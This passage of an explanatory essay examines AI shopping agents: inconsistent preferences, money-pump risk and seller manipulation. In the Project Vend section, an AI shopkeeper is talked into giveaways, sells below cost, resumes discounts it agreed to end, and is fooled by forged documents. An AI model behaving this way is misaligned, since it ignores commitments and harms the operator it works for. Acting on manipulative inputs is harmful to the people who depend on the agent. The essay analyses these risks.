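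Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several internally consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. The company board with three directors produced circular preferences in a similar way. They often predicted new answers better by assuming several rankings than by assuming one. But in some cases, such as Gemma 4 31B judging the size of cities, their method found only one ranking, so something else must have caused the contradictions.

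The third study comes closest to shopping. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to six models, then asked what she would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also showed the models pairs of offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for her to like both equally. The two kinds of answers often differed widely, and no single set of dollar values fitted both.

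A disagreement of this kind could in principle make an agent a money pump. Suppose it says that a morning flight is worth $300 to the user and an evening flight $360, but that she would trade the evening flight for the morning one plus $20. If it acted on all of these answers, it could sell her morning ticket for $300, buy an evening ticket for $360, and trade that for the morning ticket plus $20. The user would have her original ticket and $40 less.

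None of the three studies tried to trade against the models. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use an agent's circular choices to take money from the person it represents, but they only measured the choices. No published experiment seems to have taken real money from an AI shopping agent through a cycle of trades, so we don't know whether models would keep accepting the trades or stop after the first cycle, as people in laboratories soon do.

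Buchanan and Foster showed that a developer can change a model's preferences. They retrained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. The same method might let a developer remove an inconsistency, but the experiment set only one attitude in one kind of choice, and a shopping agent makes many kinds.

### The shop that gave away its stock

People have already taken real money from an AI agent acting as a seller. In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system.

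Customers talked the model into handing out discount codes and giving some things away, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. An employee asked why the shop offered a discount to Anthropic's staff when nearly all its customers worked there. The model agreed this was a good point and announced an end to the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

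The model seems to have behaved like the cardholder who knows about the late fee and keeps paying it. The loss was visible, and the model had accepted an explanation of it. Unlike the cardholder, though, the model may not have kept that explanation in its working memory.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the operators replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave the agent better records of its customers and of what it had paid for its stock, required it to research a product before quoting a price, and put a second AI agent in charge of it as a manager. Weeks with losses became rare. The manager probably accounts for only some of the improvement, because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused.

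Since these changes overlapped, we can't tell how much the better model contributed. But several of them were ordinary business controls, which work whether or not the shopkeeper has consistent preferences. A required price check stops the shopkeeper from selling below cost, just as automatic payment stops a forgetful cardholder from paying late.

The controls could also fail. When Andon Labs and Anthropic installed a similar shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its whole stock, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The operators brought in a newer model and a manager there too, but a reporter used forged documents to convince both agents that the board had suspended the manager's powers. A perfectly coherent agent could have made the same mistake, since coherence doesn't prevent false beliefs. Most of the money in these cases seems to have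 gone to people who lied to the agent or pleaded with it, and none to anyone running a money pump.

### What do we know about current models?

We know little about how current models shop. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Buecheler and colleagues published their study in October 2026, but ran their full set of tests mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. None of the shopping experiments tested the flagship models that the largest developers released in late summer and autumn 2026.

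Careful reasoning may fix some of the errors. Allouah and colleagues left it out of their tests because they thought shoppers would want quick answers. A model that compared all eight prices step by step would probably notice the cheapest. But Tang and colleagues could still sway DeepSeek-R1 with a marketing claim, even though it reasons at length before it answers.

Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a new kind of model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. Jev ignored most of the sentences that moved GPT-4o, including the more positive wording about returns, but it would still pay about 15 percent more for a product described as the number one best-seller.

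It is also unclear whether losses to sellers have led any developer to correct a shopping agent. Some errors have gone away in newer models, but developers were improving their models at almost everything during those years. Testing whether exploitation made a difference would require comparing errors that sellers profited from with similar errors that they didn't.

### A sophisticated shopper or a new target?

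An AI assistant that works as intended could protect people from many of the mistakes they make as consumers. It could include five years of ink in the cost of a printer, look up how often televisions break before the user buys a warranty, or read the user's bank statement every month and ask about subscriptions they no longer use. It would help less with payday loans, because experienced borrowers already know they will probably borrow again.

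Honest sellers should also gain when the hidden charge is unavoidable. If agents compare total prices, a ticket seller gains nothing by hiding a 15 percent fee until checkout, and a seller with lower fees wins customers.

An assistant that makes a fee easier to avoid can make hiding that fee profitable even when few customers are naive. In the bank example, hiding a $50 fee that took $10 worth of effort to avoid was profitable only if more than 20 percent of customers were naive. If an assistant watches the user's balance and cuts that effort to $1, the threshold falls to 2 percent. When 3 percent of customers are naive, banks then charge $48.50 up front, and each naive customer pays $98.50 in total for an account that costs $50 to run.

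A bank with a hidden fee costs the assistant's users only $49.50, including the effort, while an honest bank costs $50. An assistant that looks after its own user will therefore send her to the bank with the hidden fee. This is the curse of debiasing again, except that software now educates the customers. The fee would disappear only once almost everyone had such an assistant, and the last people to get one would pay the most.

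Assistants also give sellers a new target, because a trick that works on one copy of a model should work on all of them. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated sellers and shopping platforms learning such tricks by trial and error. A formula represented the AI agent, with biases based on measurements by Allouah and colleagues and others. Each consumer's gain was the product's quality minus its price.

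| Who learns from experience | Change in consumers' gains |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | Up 9.6 percent |
| Platform only | Down 27.0 percent |
| Both | Down 37.1 percent |

Sellers alone did no harm because the platform still ranked products by quality, and the better sellers could afford to spend more on their descriptions. Harm arose when the platform learned to sell the best places on the page. Position bias accounted for almost four-fifths of the total loss.

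Affonso's simulated agent never changes, and no developer fixes its biases. The simulation therefore shows how much sellers and platforms might take if the biases last, but it doesn't test whether they will.

An agent could remove much of its position bias without becoming any more consistent. It could shuffle the list of products several times, choose from each version, and buy the product it chose most often. A seller's sentence would still influence the choice, because it stays with the product in every version.
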